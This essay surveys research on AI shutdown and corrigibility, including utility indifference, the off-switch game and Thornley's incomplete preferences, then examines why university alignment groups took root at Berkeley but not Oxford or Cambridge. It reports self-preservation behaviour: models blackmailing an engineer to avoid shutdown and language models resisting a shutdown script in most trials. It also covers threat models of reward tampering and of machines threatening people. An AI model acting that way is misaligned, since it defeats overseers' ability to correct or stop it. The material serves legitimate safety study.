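Russell's argument about imitation is less secure. He cites experiments in which models tried to blackmail an engineer they expected to switch them off, and he takes these as proof of a strong instinct for self-preservation. But Bostrom's thesis offers another explanation, that a system resists being switched off because it could not then finish its task. The experiments may be alarming either way, but they do not show that the system copied a human desire to live. A model can also reproduce what an ambitious person would write without having that person's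 ambitions.

Even if Russell is right about the danger, he needs an alternative that works. CHAI made some progress towards one in 2025, when Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues published AssistanceZero, a method they used to train an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which house the person had in mind. The assistant faced more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far more than in earlier assistance games. It significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. But it had to predict what its partner would do next, which is much easier when the partner is placing blocks than when she is asking for legal advice. Companies have little commercial reason to change their methods until somebody uses this approach to build a chatbot about as capable as theirs.

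## How did each discipline treat the problem of switching a machine off?

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, divided thinking about AI safety into an Engineering approach and a Philosophy approach. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for faults that do harm now or may get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to reason from thought experiments, such as Bostrom's machine that makes paperclips. Both camps can agree that badly chosen objectives are dangerous, but the first will cite Facebook's recommendations as evidence, while the second will cite the arguments in *Superintelligence*.

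Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side, but by 2022 he thought that most machine learning researchers underrated the philosophers, that the philosophers underrated data, and that neither approach was satisfying. He uses the labels for habits of thought, so a computer scientist can be a philosopher in his sense. One might still expect a philosophy faculty to produce one kind of work and a computer science department the other. The off switch is a fair test of this, because researchers at both FHI and CHAI studied it in the 2010s.

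### Why a machine might resist

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes a 1951 broadcast in which Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works on an ordinary program, but it becomes difficult when a machine is capable enough to consider disabling the switch, talking its owner out of using it, or building another machine without one.

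Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis explains why a machine might resist being switched off. Researchers usually model such a machine as one that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the machine takes the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. Suppose a robot scores 1 for fetching coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9 and disabling it has an expected utility of 1, so the robot disables it. Russell summarises this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". When researchers say that such a machine "prefers" or "wants" something, they mean only that one option scores higher than another.

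### Paying the machine not to care

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off. It would then probably leave them alone, since a plan that ignores them is simpler and less likely to fail.

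The obvious method is to make destruction worth exactly as much to the machine as successful betrayal. But programmers who could identify betrayal and look up its value would do better to forbid it. Armstrong's method does not require them to understand the machine's goals. They tie the explosives to a random event with two outcomes, one of which almost certainly sets them off. They leave the utility of every future without the trigger as it was. Every future with the trigger gets a new utility:

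v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here ω is one possible future and u is the machine's original utility function. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are average utilities over futures that share the same past, with U(E₁) covering those in which the trigger occurs and U(E₀) those in which it does not. If the machine expects 3 when the explosives go off and 100 when they do not, the formula adds 97 to every future in which they go off. Both outcomes are then worth 100 on average, so the machine gains nothing by changing the odds. Armstrong proved that the probability of the trigger does not affect the machine's decisions before the event.

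He acknowledged the weaknesses. The event should be something like a quantum measurement, because a machine that worked out the result in advance might have to divide zero by zero. People could not sort all possible futures into the right groups, so they would have to delegate that job to the machine, which is risky. A machine that rewrote its own goals might keep the compensation but value betrayal more in situations the compensation did not cover.

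### Where indifference falls short

Five years later Armstrong co-wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which showed how much of the problem was still unsolved. The paper introduced the word "corrigible" for a machine that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, although a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. Armstrong listed an address in Oxford's philosophy faculty, and his three co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They presented the paper at a workshop of a computer science conference.

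By Soares and colleagues' definition, a corrigible machine must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the damage, and it must preserve people's ability to correct it even when it builds new systems or modifies itself. Soares and colleagues studied the off switch because it is a small, precise version of this larger problem. They did not expect anyone to install their equations in a real machine.

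In their model the machine acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the machine acts again. It has one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The simplest design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. This fails unless normal work and shutting down are worth the same to the machine. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, the machine will give up a little utility to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it will give up some to get the button pressed, and might do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

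Armstrong's compensation restores the balance. After the button is pressed, the machine receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | button pressed; a₁]

E stands for expected value. The first term credits the machine with what it would have achieved if people had left it running, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. Such a machine shuts down when told to, and it will not sacrifice anything merely to change the odds that someone presses the button. But until someone presses it, the machine acts exactly as if nobody ever will, which causes two new failures.

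Suppose the machine is about to write control software for the cranes on a building site. It will not do even a little extra work to make the cranes obey the button, because the correction compensates it for any disaster that follows when the button stops the machine but not the cranes. Soares and colleagues thought this fault was closely tied to the method's basic idea. They reported that Armstrong had a version that avoided it, but that his machine would act as if it held false beliefs and would take bad gambles.

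The other failure arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the machine will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Suppose it can also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The machine values each plan by what happens when the button stays unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the machine values that plan at 10. It would have itself shut down after every piece of bad news, as though this could prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis had used against a rival theory of rational choice. They thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this.

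Even with a perfect formula, programmers would still have to define "shut down". Stopping the cranes at once may endanger people underneath, but making the site safe first means keeping part of the machine running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open".

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong applied indifference to machines that learn their values from people. Such a machine may have reason to manipulate its teachers, because its current values count against the ones it is about to learn. He described an indifferent agent that would have no such reason.

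### Interrupting a machine that learns

In 2016 Armstrong brought the problem to mainstream machine learning with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the two would present their work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which publishes the kind of technical research that computer science departments reward.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which is the opposite of what its owner wanted. A robot with more options might learn to disable its off button instead.

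"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as part of the world it is learning about. A robot is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Interruptions do not distort what some existing programs learn. Many reinforcement learners keep a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, the program adjusts an estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. In Q-learning, a standard method, that value comes from the best action available next, even if a person forces the robot to stand still instead. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this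 by having Sarsa use the action the robot would have chosen if left alone. They also proved a weaker guarantee for an idealised learner that can cope with any deterministic world a computer could simulate.

The proofs require the program to ignore the button at random some of the time, though less and less often as it learns. Otherwise, a robot that people always stop at the same point may never find out what lies beyond it. This makes the button least reliable at the beginning, which few safety officers would like. The method also suits unexpected interruptions better than regular ones. A robot that somebody stops at two o'clock every morning should finish its work before then, but it won't do so if it assumes that nobody will stop it again.

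More importantly, Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had already written the correct reward function, whereas Armstrong's 2010 report was about a machine whose goals nobody understood. Armstrong had moved to algorithms that programmers used and got results they could apply, but for a milder problem.

### The off-switch game

Researchers at Berkeley changed the machine's goal. In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function, updates these probabilities as it observes the person's actions, and tries to earn the highest reward on average given those probabilities.

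In the off-switch game, a very short game of this kind, a robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A person who never makes mistakes will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the larger of U and 0 in every case, while the other two options commit it in advance. In symbols:

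E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is strictly greater whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Deferring to the person is then the robot's best choice by its own calculation, so nobody has to compensate it for being switched off. Economists and statisticians call this gain the value of information, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is above or below zero.

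Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Value if the action is good (0.6) | Value if the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

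Acting is worth 2, and deferring to a person who errs with probability e is worth 6 − 10e. Deferring is therefore worth 6 if she never errs and 5 if she errs one time in ten. It beats acting only when e is below 0.4. If she decided whether to press the button by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to ignore her.

If the robot thinks the action is good with some probability p of at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10, and deferring to a person who errs with probability e is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to make a mistake than the robot. If p is 0.99, the person must err less than once in a hundred decisions for deferring to be better. The safety of the design therefore depends on the robot staying unsure, because a robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring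 to a perfect person and loses by deferring to anyone else.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a less severe form of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They accepted that deference is sometimes wrong, and gave the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know which plan to propose. In their simulations, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

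They also admitted that the person is the robot's only source of information in this game. If it could learn what she wants another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The follow-up *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of belief and human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The idea for the follow-up came from a workshop in a series linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the two groups were already working on each other's models.

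### What if the machine's beliefs are wrong?

Before the Berkeley paper appeared, Soares and colleagues had considered and rejected the idea of making a machine unsure of its goals. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, and who assume that they can object if it behaves alarmingly. The machine would be unsure what satisfies people, and would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty about what satisfies people would not solve the problem, because the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal.

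Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this into an exact objection. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) In his example, a person has one of two equally likely sets of wishes. A risky action is worth 2 to her under the first and −50 under the second, while a safe action is worth 1 under either. The machine knows these odds, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus in its reward function, which would make it score the risky action as +54 under the second set.

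A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. It may conclude from her objections that she has the second set of wishes, but it then rates the action even higher. The disaster happens in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can hope to gain in the rest. An off switch does not help if the machine treats the order to shut down as more advice.

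Carey then tried making the switch a hard-wired command that the machine must obey. The person can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores her, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This works only until the machine finds a way to avoid situations where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down stops a faulty machine, but a working one will shut down too and do no work. Simple compensation like Armstrong's works if avoiding the switch reduces the machine's reward. It fails if avoiding the switch increases that reward even slightly, perhaps because the machine can reuse the switch's parts.

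The Berkeley researchers had foreseen some of this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, and they planned to study machines with mistaken models. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Russell had also proposed that the machine obey for a fixed period and then test how well it had predicted the person's orders. If it had predicted them badly, it would defer to the person from then on. Carey responded with the example of a machine that cannot distinguish shutting down from another action. It would appear to predict every order perfectly and could then permanently ignore the order to shut down.

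A stronger reply combines the two approaches, which Carey himself allowed for. He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that could override the rest of the machine. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system as an assistance game. Uncertainty would give the machine a reason to defer to humans while its design was roughly right, and the module could override it if the design was wrong. But Carey also required that a faulty machine have no reason to remove the module, which is the problem Soares and colleagues had left open.

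CHAI acknowledged the objection. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, repeats Carey's warning that badly specified uncertainty can lead a machine to reject correction.

Much of the later technical work on assistance games concerns how to play them well. For example, the published results for AssistanceZero, a Minecraft assistant from 2025, show that it saved its partner effort. That gives little evidence about whether a machine would accept being switched off.

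*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes a proof that a machine may be unable to identify a person's goal from an action, even if she acts perfectly. This happens when every best action for one goal is also a best action for another. Suppose the first goal has one best action, the second has that action and one more, and the machine thinks the goals equally likely. When it sees the shared action, it can be only two-thirds sure of the first goal. The paper's remedy relies on people choosing actions that reveal their goals and on machines interpreting those actions accordingly.

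### Philosophers return to the button

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, returned to the 2015 problem and asked which principles of rational choice cause it. His main argument, as Thorstad describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), concerns a machine that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumed that the machine's preferences are consistent in several familiar ways, that it plans by working backwards from later choices, and that it has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. Such a machine will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what happens afterwards. The law paper *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that such machines will often do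 this even when they have to give something up to do it.

Anyone who wants a machine that leaves its shutdown button alone must therefore give up one of the assumptions or build a machine with no preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley chose the second option. His machine has preferences only between futures of the same length. It would rather do more good than less in a five-hour run, but it has no preference between a five-hour run and a two-hour run.

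A gap in preferences differs from Armstrong's indifference. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra pound. Somebody who cannot choose between law and music may still be undecided after the law firm adds a pound, because she lacks a preference between them without valuing them equally. Soares and colleagues had worried that an indifferent machine could win a lottery and then have a great deal to lose by shutting down. A gap in the machine's preferences is more stable, because small changes in value do not close it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Thornley's approach, unlike Berkeley's, would not need the machine to be uncertain about its objective.

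Besides proving theorems, Thornley worked with five colleagues, led by Carissa Cullen, to train reinforcement learning programs in small grid worlds. In each world, a program collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. As Thorstad describes their 2026 results, the team rewarded the programs for choosing at random between long and short games while collecting as many coins as possible in each. The programs learned to do both almost perfectly.

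Thorstad objects that choosing at random how long to run makes a machine worse at its job. If a short game allows one coin and a long game allows two, a program that picks a length at random will collect 1.5 on average, while an ordinary learner will collect 2. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen's team knew that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. The objection is strongest for tasks in which a machine should prolong its own work, for instance by recharging a battery. It is weaker where people decide how long the machine runs, because they want to prevent the machine from prolonging its own run.

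Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows much about catastrophes. In the theorem, nobody has yet asked the machine to stop. An urgent request would be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and a machine that gave any weight to what people want would take it into account. Thorstad compares disobedience with catastrophe by noting that his dog does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. Though he is a philosopher answering another philosopher, he relies partly on the Berkeley model. Carey's objection to that model therefore applies to his argument too, since a machine with a sign error in its goals could treat the same urgent request as a reason to continue.

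Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson questioned whether a machine should be neutral about whether its shutdown button was pressed. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), they proposed giving a machine the goal of being switched off. If it found a way to escape human control, it would press its own button. The shutdown would also act as a "tripwire", warning people that the machine had acquired dangerous abilities.

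The main difficulty, which Soares and colleagues had raised, is that such a machine might threaten or hurt people to make them switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this is not so serious. They are right if the machine can reach the button, because then it doesn't need to threaten anyone. But the machine is useful only while something keeps it from the button, and during that time it has a reason to pressure whoever controls the button.

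In March 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer also proposed a machine whose primary goal is to be switched off, according to *The Law of Stop*. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon had argued in December 2025 that safe AI requires both uncertainty, as in the Berkeley work, and incomplete preferences, as in Thornley's.

### Tests on language models

For years nobody could test these arguments on a machine that understood what an off switch was. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues have now tested them on thirteen language models, and Thorstad describes their results in detail. The researchers gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between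 88% and 95% of the time.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared.

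These results partly fit the coffee robot example, since the models had a task to finish and some of them finished it. But they may have been unsure which of two instructions to follow, and none of the tasks involved real harm. Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence about machines on the brink of a catastrophe, which seems fair. The experiments don't show that a more capable model would be as easy to persuade, and most of the resistance that remained after the first clear instruction came from a single product.

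### Who contributed what?

Most of the early work on the off switch was philosophy by Steinhardt's definitions, whichever department it came from. "The Off-Switch Game" analyzes an imaginary robot and an imaginary person. The Berkeley team behind it ran some simulations of the game but did not test any existing system or recruit human subjects. Armstrong, who worked in a philosophy faculty, proved theorems about two learning algorithms that programmers were already using, so his work was closer to engineering than the Berkeley team's was that year.

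In a later dispute, two machine learning researchers offered a proof and a philosopher offered evidence about real systems, almost the reverse of the expected roles. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the agent's behaviour so far, and most such goals favour staying on. Thorstad, the philosopher, pointed out that language models learn general concepts and apply them to new cases, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

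Some of the contributions do reflect the discipline they came from. The Berkeley group's central idea, that pressing the button gives information about what a person wants, came from Russell's earlier work on inferring goals from behaviour. The result about Q-learning and Sarsa required knowing how the two methods update their estimates. Philosophers were good at stating what a solution must achieve and at finding the hidden assumptions that made proposed solutions fail. Thornley's use of incomplete preferences draws on a long debate about rational choice that few machine learning students would meet in their courses.

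The Machine Intelligence Research Institute employed three of the four people who named corrigibility, and it also supported Carey's paper. Its researchers wrote in the language of decision theory and presented the work to computer scientists, but they had no backing from a university philosophy or computer science department.

The sharper disagreement was over which part of a machine people should rely on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relied on the machine's beliefs about human wishes to make it accept correction. Soares, Armstrong and Carey wanted a switch that would work even if those beliefs were wrong. Engineers reason in much the same way when they install an emergency brake, so this view does not seem distinctively philosophical. Researchers who now build shutdown tests draw on all of this work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning any record of an AI agent's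 actions into such a test, cites Russell, Soares and Thornley.

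## Why did technical faculty take up alignment in some universities and not others?

Oxford and Cambridge both have computer science and engineering departments with many machine learning researchers. A professor in any of these departments could have started an alignment group, regardless of what the university's philosophers and historians were doing. A few did alignment work, but it didn't become as established in a department at either university as it did at Berkeley. Discipline can't explain that difference, because the Berkeley researchers are computer scientists too.

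Six explanations seem likely. Alignment research may have needed a tenured professor, whom a university can't easily dismiss for choosing an unfashionable subject. It may have needed existing research to build on, as assistance games built on Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning. It may have needed doctoral students to run experiments, or donors to pay for them. Nearby AI companies may have helped by sharing ideas and models, or done harm by hiring researchers away. The university's hiring rules may have kept out suitable researchers.

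These advantages tend to come together, since a famous professor attracts both money and students. The most useful cases are therefore universities that had some of them but not others. Alignment research counts as established at a university if a technical professor built a group that trained doctoral students in it and lasted for some years.

### Where the 2015 money went

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Jaan Tallinn of CSER also helped to found, issued the 2015 open letter on safe and beneficial AI. Elon Musk responded by committing $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants and 37 won, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total for that round as $6.5 million.

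The winners included some of the most senior people in AI. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wanted to build programs that detect situations their designers didn't foresee and ask a person for help. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a past president of the same association, wanted robots that could explain their decisions. Well-known computer scientists accepted money for safety research a year before CHAI opened.

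Donors' choices do not seem to have decided where alignment took root, since Oxford did no better than Berkeley despite larger grants to its researchers. The largest grant in the round, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI strategy and policy. Sandberg puts the total for FHI's researchers at $1.8 million, more than a quarter of the round. Russell received about $340,000 from the same donor, according to Open Philanthropy.

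The round also produced something close to a controlled comparison, because it funded Russell and FHI's Owain Evans to work on nearly the same problem: how a machine can infer preferences from people whose abilities are limited. Russell pointed out that a machine should not take our failure to cure cancer as evidence that we don't care about it. Evans gave the example of drivers, who often plan worse routes than Google Maps.

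Evans's research led to papers and an online book. Russell opened a centre the following year, and by 2022 it had about 25 doctoral students. Neither the topic nor the donor's interest in it can explain this difference. But Russell was a famous professor who could supervise students, while Evans was an early-career researcher, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the department from that of seniority.

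The grants were also too small to establish a research group. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) found that many projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would expect one graduate student to cost. The money arrived as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and to get university approval for hires. Before admitting a doctoral student, a professor needs to know how to fund the later years of the degree.

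The grants still had some effect. Recipients reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that they had organised or joined. A member of the foundation's staff thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and another nine were promising enough that the foundation might have funded them itself. The foundation admitted it had not studied the projects in depth.

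### When existing research fits too well

An existing research programme makes it easier for a professor to take up a new problem, but also to relabel old work as work on that problem. Open Philanthropy became more worried after 2015 about proposals that mention AI safety but continue research the applicants would have done anyway, though it did not say which projects it meant.

Two of the 2015 projects earned grants for beneficial AI despite being only loosely connected to alignment. Michael Wellman, of the University of Michigan, studied whether automated traders could destabilise financial markets. Bart Selman, of Cornell, used computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, to estimate whether superhuman thinking is feasible. Both subjects are reasonable, but neither researcher proposed to study how to make a machine pursue what people intend.

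Wellman and Selman joined CHAI as collaborators in 2016, each with a colleague from his department. Michigan and Cornell therefore had tenured computer scientists, donor money, doctoral students and a direct connection to Berkeley. Neither university seems to have built a comparable centre. As far as one can tell from outside, both lacked a professor who made alignment his or her main subject. Open Philanthropy had singled out Russell for this kind of focus.

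Russell's seniority also gave him access to government funders. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic computer science, contacted him partly because of the open letter, and would have been unlikely to contact a junior professor. Russell then argued that one of the agency's calls for proposals should include language similar to the 2015 grant programme's. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence over government funding than it had thought.

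Donors had better results when they backed people who kept working on the subject. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, received a grant in 2015 to study systems that can detect when their assumptions no longer hold. His doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt received a separate $88,050 for a summer programme. The grants also helped him organise a workshop at ICML in 2016, which Open Philanthropy thought had helped build the field.

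In 2018 Open Philanthropy tried to reach technical departments more directly, through fellowships for doctoral students in machine learning. One of that year's fellows, Aditi Raghunathan, was another of Liang's students and was trying to make learning systems provably reliable. The fellows were free to decide which research was most valuable, and they met once or twice a year. Such a fellowship can change what a student works on without the department hiring anyone, but the student still needs a supervisor who approves.

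### Oxford had supervisors and students

FHI tried something similar at Oxford in the same year. According to the University of Oxford, it had awarded 16 doctoral scholarships in the two years before the philosophy faculty's 2021 statement. This was a large programme for the faculty, which had secured 60 scholarships from a research council and the university's own funds over the whole assessment period, beginning in 2014. The Global Priorities Institute offered one a year, and the Institute for Ethics in AI planned at least two.

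The scholarships let FHI avoid the appointment panels that had made it hard to hire senior people from other fields. Each student already had a place in computer science or engineering, so the philosophers did not have to judge whether that student was a good computer scientist. FHI only had to pay the students and invite them to take part in its research.

Some of the 16 scholars were in law, medicine or zoology, so not all of them linked philosophy with technical departments. Those in technical departments still needed a professor there willing to supervise a thesis on alignment.

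Oxford did have such professors, including Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher in the engineering department. From 2011 he worked on a programme about future technology that Bostrom directed. There he and the economist Carl Frey produced the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg calls widely cited and widely misunderstood. Osborne later supervised Michael Cohen's doctorate, and both were among the people associated with FHI who gave evidence to the British Parliament.

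In 2022 Cohen, Osborne and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argued that a sufficiently advanced program trained on rewards might try to take control of the reward itself. Its experience does not show whether the reward comes from pleasing people or from a certain number appearing in its memory. The program therefore has reason to test the second possibility, and if it is capable enough, it may act to stop people from changing the number. This alignment research came from an engineering department, and its argument would have fit in *Superintelligence*.

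But this work did not lead to an Oxford equivalent of CHAI. The philosophy faculty said in 2021 that FHI would develop its links with computer science, although by then FHI had lost the right to hire. When FHI closed in 2024, Oxford's technical departments lost a source of scholarships and a place where their safety-minded students could meet.

Oxford seems to have had several technical researchers who were interested in alignment but no professor who led a large group devoted to it. FHI's hiring limits cannot explain why computer science and engineering did not build their own group, because those departments make their own appointments. Distance from industry cannot explain it either, since DeepMind is in London, about an hour away.

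### Cambridge lost its professor

Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, also took an early interest. In 2015 he won a grant to study AI agents that would watch other AI agents and report bad behaviour. He proposed one year of exploratory work, with a possible extension if it went well.

David Krueger, who had written the long analysis of extinction risk with CHAI's Andrew Critch, later joined Cambridge's engineering department as an assistant professor. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, he wrote that he had entered AI because he was worried about its effects on society, and that the main goal of his work was to increase "AI existential safety". He also thought technical research alone was unlikely to be decisive, because the world faced an unprecedented coordination problem. The department still hired him, so its hiring rules did not exclude people with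 such views.

David Krueger's new research group was short of computing equipment, and in February 2021 a philanthropic fund awarded it $200,000 for computers. The fund's page, *David Krueger*, explains that the group had fewer than two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in machine learning) for each member, and none of the best ones. The fund hoped that a professor with a laboratory would produce a steady supply of safety researchers. The grant covered only computers, but it was more than many of the 2015 projects received over three years.

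Krueger has since left and is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. He also served as a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He was appointed to one of Canada's national AI chairs in 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists a doctoral student he supervises in Montreal.

The supply of researchers that the donor had hoped for moved with Krueger. Existing students can often finish under a supervisor who has left, but new applicants to Cambridge's engineering department can no longer choose him as a supervisor. CSER and CFI could not easily fill the gap, because they do little alignment research. Cambridge may appoint somebody else, and other engineers there work on related subjects. But a group that depends on one untenured professor can disappear within a few years, even at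 a university with two centres devoted to the future of AI.

### Three ways to acquire an alignment group

A university can hire someone who already works on alignment, as MIT did with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had developed the off-switch game at Berkeley. He describes himself in *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* as an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. He was an assistant professor in 2022, when he received an early-career fellowship from a private foundation, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*.

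His Algorithmic Alignment Group has moved well beyond the subject of his doctorate. It lists papers from 2025 on how companies' choices shape the misuse of video deepfakes, on the risks of models that anyone can download, and on whether tests of a model's cultural values are reliable. Another paper extends assistance games to an open-ended range of goals. It directly continues Russell's programme, which suggests that CHAI's students carried its ideas to other departments.

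Berkeley hired Steinhardt in the same way. He had earned his doctorate at Stanford and worked at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), before becoming a professor in statistics and in electrical engineering and computer sciences. He too won a private fellowship as an assistant professor. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* dates the fellowship to 2023 and describes his plan to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems. Berkeley therefore has a second line of alignment research, which does not depend on Russell or on assistance games.

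Existing professors can also move into alignment. Samuel Bowman joined New York University (NYU) as a specialist in language technology and built tests of how well models understand long texts. On an older version of his university page, he announced that he had received tenure and was organising a new AI safety group. Tenure may have made the change less risky. His earlier work also suited it, because a researcher who measures what language models can do is well placed to test whether they behave as intended.

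Montreal is the most dramatic example of a professor changing subject. Yoshua Bengio had tenure, many students and a share of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. These advantages made little difference to alignment before he decided to work on it. Krueger was already worried about extinction when he studied in Montreal with Bengio and others, but Montreal did not become known for safety research until Bengio began to speak and write about catastrophic risk in 2023.

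The remaining route to alignment is through a related problem. In 2015 Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke University, received a grant to build an AI system that could make plausible moral judgements. He planned to survey people about what matters morally, use machine learning to find patterns in their answers, and use game theory to balance conflicting considerations. He later moved to Carnegie Mellon and founded a laboratory on cooperation among AI systems. Cooperation is close to alignment but not quite the same problem, since two AI systems could each do exactly what their owners want and still end up in a destructive conflict.

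### Which factor separates the cases?

The table treats Michigan and Cornell together because their records are so similar.

| University | Professor who made alignment a main subject | Tenured at the start? | Earlier research that fitted | Outside money | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Russell; later Steinhardt | Russell yes, Steinhardt no | Inferring goals; reliable machine learning | Large grants and a fellowship | A centre and a second group |
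| MIT | Hadfield-Menell | No | Assistance games | Fellowship | Active group |
| NYU | Bowman | Yes | Testing language models | Includes a small company gift | Active group, founder on leave |
| Montreal | Bengio; later Krueger | Bengio yes, Krueger no | Deep learning | National AI chair for Krueger | Active research |
| Cambridge (engineering) | Krueger, until he left | No | Deep learning | $200,000 for computers | Lost its leader |
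| Carnegie Mellon | Conitzer, in part | Yes | Game theory and ethics | 2015 grant to Veloso | Neighbouring research |
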